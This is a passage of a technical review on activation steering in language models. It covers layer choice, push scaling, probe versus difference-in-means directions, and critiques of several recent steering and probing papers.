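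Steering needs a direction that carries the property, later layers that still respond to that direction, and a push of the right size. The first requirement rules out layers where the property hasn't formed yet. The second often favours earlier layers, because more blocks remain above them. Through attention, a push at one token also changes what later tokens receive from it in every layer above. After the last layer there is no more attention, so a push there can affect later tokens only by changing which word the model outputs.

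### Scaling the push

Hidden states usually get longer with depth, and each block rescales its input before using it, so the same vector has less effect in a later layer. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns a hidden state of length 50 by about 11 degrees, but turns one of length 200 by only about 3 degrees. Turning the longer state by 11 degrees would take a vector of length 40. A sweep that adds vectors of equal length at every layer is therefore biased towards early layers, whatever the property.

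A common solution is to scale the push to the hidden state, using a direction $v$ of length one:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + a\,\lVert h_\ell \rVert\, v$$

This makes it easier to compare layers within one model, but not to compare different models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports hidden states with a norm of about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B, all at a normalised depth of about 0.44. With $a = 0.1$, the push disturbed Gemma's predictions on unrelated text about 100 times as much as those of the other two models, so the researchers used $a = 0.01$ for Gemma.

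They measured this disturbance as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the push, over 200 neutral sentences. For small pushes, the disturbance grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the push quadruples it. They then compared directions at equal disturbance instead of equal strength, because otherwise a direction could look better just by disrupting the model more.

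Hundia and colleagues handled strength differently, trying 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 times the difference in means at each layer. For open-ended replies, they kept a combination of layer and strength only if more than 28 of 32 replies were reasonably fluent. This filter is necessary because the language model that graded the replies could give incoherent ones a high score. In one example, Gemma-2-9B, steered at layer 25 with a multiple of 10, repeated the same question over and over, and the grader rated the reply +3 for willingness to be corrected, on a scale from −5 to 5.

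### Probe-best and steer-best layers

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct claim that probing misleads about which layer to steer. Wang, Dang and colleagues studied emotions in three models that accept text, sound and images. At every layer, they trained a linear probe and separately steered the model's text towards an emotion, with a push scaled to the hidden state. The table gives the paper's normalised depth in brackets, where the last layer is 1.00.

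| Model | Layers | Probe-best layer | Steer-best layer | Gap | Correlation between curves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 7 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 10 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 9 | 0.36 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the best steering layer stays in a narrow band of depths across architectures, while the best probing layer can be almost anywhere. They tested three models, which is too few to establish this. If the best steering layers fell at random depths, all three would lie within a band this narrow about 17% of the time.

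The test for a gap between probing and steering was also easy to pass. The researchers had decided in advance that a model would pass if probing and steering performance had a correlation below 0.30 across layers or peaked at least five layers apart. All three models met only the second criterion. But two layers picked at random from a model of this depth are at least five apart 70–77% of the time, so all three models would pass by chance about 40% of the time. The correlations were positive, so layers with better probes tended to steer better.

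The position of Qwen's probe peak is also doubtful. Its curve shows how well probes trained on speech and images classify emotions in text, not how well a probe trained on text would. Accuracy peaked at about 56%, compared with 20% for guessing. With only 125 texts, the standard error is over 4 points, although comparisons between layers on the same texts are somewhat more precise. By layer 20, where steering peaked, the probes had already reached 95% of their peak accuracy, less than 3 points below it.

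In the paper, steering at a layer other than the one where the probe performed best was 26 times as effective as steering at that layer. The table gives the effects behind this ratio. Each effect is the average rise, over 30 prompts, in the probability that a separate classifier assigns to joy.

| Layers pushed in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Effect on joy | 95% interval | Effect of a random direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
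| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | 0.019 |

The figure divides 0.549, from a push at four layers, by 0.021, from a push at one. When both pushes are at one layer, the values are 0.152 and 0.021. That is still a sevenfold difference, but both intervals include zero, so the ratio is very uncertain.

Wang and colleagues argue that where steering is applied matters more than how many layers are steered. But moving a single push from layer 27 to layer 18 raised the effect by 0.13, while going from one layer to four raised it by another 0.40. Steering four layers also makes the total push larger. Separating position from strength would require steering four late layers, or steering one middle layer harder.

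Their sweep of single layers, which used 20 prompts and five random seeds per layer, is better evidence. The effect on joy was near zero in the first six layers and the last three, so the last layers are a poor place to steer this model toward more joyful writing. The effect on joy peaked at 0.194 at layer 18, and the peaks for anger (0.079 at layer 17) and sadness (0.040 at layer 20) were much lower.

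Joy steering did not replicate in MiniCPM. Steering at four layers at once had an effect of 0.415 in Phi-4 but only 0.022 in MiniCPM, with an interval from −0.064 to 0.122. With an effect that small, the best single layer in MiniCPM's sweep could easily be noise. If so, the claim of a shared band depends mostly on two models.

To explain where steering works, Wang and colleagues proposed a model with two factors, the probe's accuracy $p(L)$ at layer $L$ and the number of layers still to come:

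$$\text{steer}(L) \propto \max(0,\, p(L) - \theta) \times \max(0,\, L_{\max} - L - \tau)$$

They chose the thresholds $\theta$ and $\tau$ separately for each language model. The formula then predicted a steering peak at layer 20 for Qwen, which matched the measured peak, and at layer 16 for Phi-4, one layer too late. These two results are weak evidence for the formula, because each model had two adjustable thresholds and only one measured peak to match. For MiniCPM, the formula predicted layer 10, nine layers too early.

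No choice of thresholds could have fixed this. After the layer where the probe is most accurate, the first factor can't be higher and the second is always lower, so the product can't peak after that layer. In MiniCPM, steering worked best nine layers later, so if that measurement is right, the formula is wrong for this model.

### d′ as a guide to steering layers

Hundia and colleagues reached a more encouraging conclusion about choosing layers by d′ along the steering direction. They tested five behaviours, such as sycophancy and resistance to being shut down, in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and measured how much of the best layer's improvement over the unsteered model each shortcut recovered. "Top three" means trying each of the three layers with the highest d′ and keeping the one that does best on validation prompts.

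| Task and source of the direction | Top layer | Top three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Open-ended, average over the reply | 89% | 100% |
| Open-ended, last token before the reply | 80% | 99% |
| Open-ended, last token of the reply | 33% | 90% |

These are medians over the 15 combinations of model and behaviour. Trying five strengths at each of 22 layers took 110 steered runs, compared with 15 for the top three layers and 5 for the top one. Testing fewer layers did worse in some combinations than the medians suggest. With averaged replies, the top three layers for resistance to shutdown in Llama reached a score of 0.50, while the best layer reached 0.76.

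The comparison also lacks a fixed-layer baseline. In multiple choice, the best layers for Llama and Qwen were between 11 and 18, except for one at 20. Always steering at layer 14 might have recovered much of the gain without using d′. Similarly, in Billa's experiments on factual answers, a fixed layer did nearly as well as choosing the layer by lens accuracy.

Directions from the last token of the reply show the same gap that Wang and colleagues describe. For three of the five behaviours in Qwen3.5-9B, d′ was highest at layers 24 to 30, but steering worked best at layers 14 to 18. For willingness to be corrected, steering scored at most 0.60 at the three layers with the highest d′, compared with 0.93 at the best layer overall.

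A higher d′ doesn't make the ranking of layers more reliable. Directions from the last token before the reply had the highest values, with maxima between 15.6 and 29.3, but the layer with the highest d′ recovered less of the gain than it did with averaged replies, where d′ never exceeded 6.9. At the last token before the reply, the two classes differ in a standing instruction to show the behaviour or its opposite, which is easy to detect whether or not the direction steers well.

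### Why the findings differ

One possible reason is that accuracy levels off while d′ keeps growing, so d′ might still distinguish between layers where probe accuracy is flat. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* includes a sweep over ten depths that can be used to test this. The table shows six of them for Llama-3.1-8B. For truthfulness, the steering effect is the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the best false one. For sentiment, it is the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones as the next token. At every layer, the steering vector's norm was 10% of the hidden state's norm.

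| Normalised depth | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthfulness: AUROC | 0.931 | 0.946 | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.948 | 0.937 |
| Truthfulness: steering effect | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Sentiment: AUROC | 0.957 | 0.971 | 0.980 | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.964 |
| Sentiment: steering effect | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.14 |

If we convert AUROC to d′ with the formula for bell curves of equal width, d′ falls by about 13% between depths 0.44 and 0.88 for truthfulness and by about 12% for sentiment. Over the same layers, the steering effect for truthfulness almost disappears, while the effect for sentiment rises by a third. A rule that looks only at separability therefore can't choose the right layer for both, whether it uses accuracy or d′. (The conversion gives d′ along the best direction in a family of probes. Along the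 difference in means, d′ might vary more with depth.)

Hundia and colleagues also swept only layers 10 to 31, leaving out the early layers, where a property can already be readable but steering is often weak. MiniCPM's probe-best layer, at a depth of 0.29, would be just outside the equivalent range. But in Llama and Qwen, which have 32 layers, the sweep included the last layer, so the limited range can't explain why choosing layers by d′ mostly avoided the late layers, where the probe was misleading in Qwen2.5-Omni.

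Token position is also only a partial explanation. Wang and colleagues averaged over tokens, which worked best for Hundia and colleagues, but they averaged over texts, recordings and images from a dataset instead of the model's own replies, and they studied emotions, not behaviours.

The two papers also define success differently. Wang and colleagues mainly counted the layers between two peaks, while Hundia and colleagues measured how much of the steering effect a shortcut loses. The two measures can give very different results. The next table applies both to the ten-depth sweep.

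| Property and model | Probe-best layer | Steer-best layer | Share of best steering effect at probe-best layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 10 | 73% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen3.5-9B | 16 | 14 | 94% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma-3-12B | 24 | 21 | 68% |
| Sentiment, Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 28 | 75% |
| Sentiment, Qwen3.5-9B | 18 | 28 | 77% |
| Sentiment, Gemma-3-12B | 21 | 24 | 76% |

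For sentiment in Llama, the probe and steering peaks are 14 layers apart, yet steering at the probe-best layer keeps three quarters of the best effect. For truthfulness in Gemma, the peaks are three layers apart, but the loss is larger. Across these six cases, choosing the layer by probe accuracy loses between 6% and 32% of the best effect, far less than the near-total failure that Wang and colleagues found at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Omni. That loss may be acceptable to someone who can't run a steering sweep.

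### Why some properties steer best in late layers

Billa's factual answers, such as "Europe", steered best near the top of the network, while behaviours such as sycophancy usually steer best near the middle. The number of tokens needed to express a fact or a behaviour doesn't seem to explain this difference alone. Facts take one token and behaviours take many, but the multiple-choice questions in Hundia and colleagues' study also have one-token answers, and the best layers for them were mostly between 11 and 18 of 32.

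A better explanation is that the best layer depends on whether the same token expresses the property in every prompt. Close to the output, a push mainly raises the scores of tokens whose unembedding vectors point in a similar direction, so it favours the same tokens whatever the question. This is ideal if the target is always "Europe". In the multiple-choice data, however, the answer that shows the behaviour is "A" in half the questions and "B" in the rest, so a late push towards "A" would hurt on half of them. A push in the middle layers can work for both, because later layers can still combine the behaviour with the options in the question.

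Sentiment and truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B both fit this account. The sentiment test used the same 16 words for every review, and steering stayed strong in late layers, whereas the words that make an answer true change with every question, and steering for truthfulness faded soon after the middle. The tool-calling experiments also fit, since pushing the model towards a particular tool's name worked best overall at the last layer.

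Pushing toward joy in the late layers of Qwen2.5-Omni had almost no effect, even though happy words are much the same in every text. This is probably because the classifier judged up to 80 tokens of free text. No happy word would fit at most positions, so slightly raising the scores of happy words changes little. A push in the middle layers can change what the text is about, and attention carries that change to later tokens.

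Wang and colleagues suggest that steering at late layers happens after the model's next token is already determined. As evidence, they found that the name of the emotion typically did not enter the logit lens's top 50 tokens until layer 23 of Qwen2.5-Omni. Billa's results are evidence against this as a general rule, because steering worked best at layers where many of the answers could already be decoded with the lens.

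### The best probe is usually not the best push

Even at a single layer, the direction that reads a property best tends to differ from the one that steers it best. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compared a whole family of directions:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference in means, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is very large, $w_\lambda$ points along $\delta$. As $\lambda$ gets smaller, $w_\lambda$ accounts more for correlated noise, which makes it a better probe up to a point. The natural unit for $\lambda$ is $\tau$, the average variance per coordinate within the classes.

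At the main layer, probing worked best with $\lambda$ between $\tau$ and $3\tau$, where AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98. The difference in means scored 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, which gives directions much closer to the difference in means. In the sweep over layers, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property, though the ranges of near-best directions overlapped in four of those 59.

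The earlier example with correlated noise shows why this can happen. Its class means differ only in the first coordinate, but the best probe is proportional to (1, −0.9). A push of length 1 along the probe moves the hidden state by 0.74 in the first coordinate and −0.67 in the second, so almost half of its squared length is in a coordinate where the class means are the same.

If only the component of a push along the difference in means affects the model, the effect should be proportional to the strength of the push times its cosine with that difference. For truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ should then steer 38% as well as the difference in means for the same side effect, but the measured figure was 21%. Across the three models, the measured figure ranged from 21% to 64%.

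For sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as the difference in means, and a direction between the two steered 27–56% more strongly. But the probes were fitted on whole reviews, while steering started from short openings. With the same short texts for both, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ steered only 22–54% as well as the difference in means, and the intermediate direction kept a clear advantage in only one of the three models. The difference in means is therefore the safest default for steering, even when a fitted probe separates the classes far better.

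This also complicates comparing the layer where a probe works best with the layer where steering works best. Wang and colleagues read emotions with a fitted probe but steered with a version of the difference in means, so their two layers may differ partly because the directions differ. Measuring d′ along the steering direction avoids this problem, which could be one reason it was a better guide to which layer to steer.

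### When a push fades

A push can also have a clear effect at first that fades before the output. In *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rated, after each sentence, how happy or sad the story was so far. The researchers chose layer 9 because a linear probe there predicted these ratings well, close to the best of any layer. But pushing along the probe's weights at a single layer left the ratings unchanged. Probes at the layers soon after the push detected it, but probes a few layers further on did not. When the researchers pushed at every layer from 7 to 14, the effect lasted to the output.

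Bigelow and colleagues conclude that later layers corrected the single push. But a single push along the difference in means did change the ratings, so any correction must depend on the direction of the push. Later layers may never have used the direction of the probe's weights.

A weaker signal in later probes doesn't prove that later layers are correcting the steering push. The direction that represents a property changes between layers, so a later probe may miss a push that is still fully present in the residual stream. The push also becomes a smaller part of the hidden states as their norm grows, even if no layer counteracts it.

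Pushing at eight layers solves several of these problems. Each push follows its own layer's direction, and the last one starts at layer 14 instead of layer 9. The total push is also larger. Assuming the hidden states have the same norm at every layer and nothing cancels the pushes, eight equal pushes would add up to 2.8 times the length of one if they were perpendicular, and eight times if they were parallel. A single push at layer 14 with the same total length would help show which of these differences matters.

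### Choosing a layer in practice

The most reliable way to choose a layer is to steer at each candidate and measure the result. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) did this for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. At every layer, they computed the difference in means between replies with and without a trait, averaged over the reply's tokens. They then steered with each layer's vector, kept the one that brought out the trait most strongly, and also used it to monitor the trait. Choosing the layer by steering loses little monitoring accuracy, because probes for many properties work almost equally well over a wide range of layers.

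If steering at every layer takes too much compute, ranking the layers by d′ can narrow the candidates. Testing the top three is much safer than testing only the top one, and adding a layer near the middle and one near the end guards against a misleading ranking. The late layer is especially worth including if a fixed set of words expresses the property. The steering strength has to be chosen separately at each layer, while checking that the output stays fluent, and the final test should use new prompts.

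The sweep should also account for layers where steering moves the behaviour the wrong way. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, tested sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They report that the difference in means steered the wrong way at most layers on three of the four tasks. They explain this with curvature, the second derivative of a behaviour's loss with respect to the steering vector. A small change to the vector along the most sharply curved directions can change behaviour a lot, and differently from prompt to prompt. Removing 15 of these directions barely changed the steering vector, which kept a cosine above 0.97 with the original, but improved open-ended replies in all 25 conditions tested.

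Azizi and colleagues also use the flattest directions to find the best steering layer for each task. But they tested only three layers per task in each model, and some were very close together. In Mistral-7B, they tested layers 19, 20 and 21 for sycophancy and layers 8, 10 and 12 for refusal. These tests can't show whether the best layer for sycophancy is later than the best layer for refusal.

The paper defines wrong-way steering as the steered model giving a target token a lower probability than an opposite token, without subtracting the unsteered model's preference. If the code follows this definition, a model that preferred the opposite token before steering and still does counts as steered the wrong way, even if steering moved it toward the target.

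Models that reason at length before answering can be steered without choosing a steering layer. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) trained probes on unfinished reasoning to predict what the model would do, such as refuse a request or comply. The probes identified the more likely outcome 64–91% of the time. To steer the model, they sampled several candidates for the next sentence and kept the one that the probe rated most likely to lead to the desired behaviour. This method doesn't change the hidden states directly, so it needs only a layer where the outcome is readable.

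In two of three models, this gave better text than steering with the difference in means. In the third, it worked on two datasets where ordinary steering failed, and did about equally well on the other four. The drawback is having to generate several versions of every sentence.

Kortukov and colleagues also found that probes trained only on final answers, where the behaviour has already happened, were much worse at predicting it from earlier reasoning. They argue that ordinary steering vectors have the same flaw, because they also come from finished replies. Part of the gap could be because these probes weren't trained on hidden states from the reasoning, and the gap did shrink towards the end of the reasoning. Still, a layer sweep on finished replies may find the layer where a behaviour is easiest to recognise afterwards, which may not be the layer where the model's computation determines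 whether it will happen.
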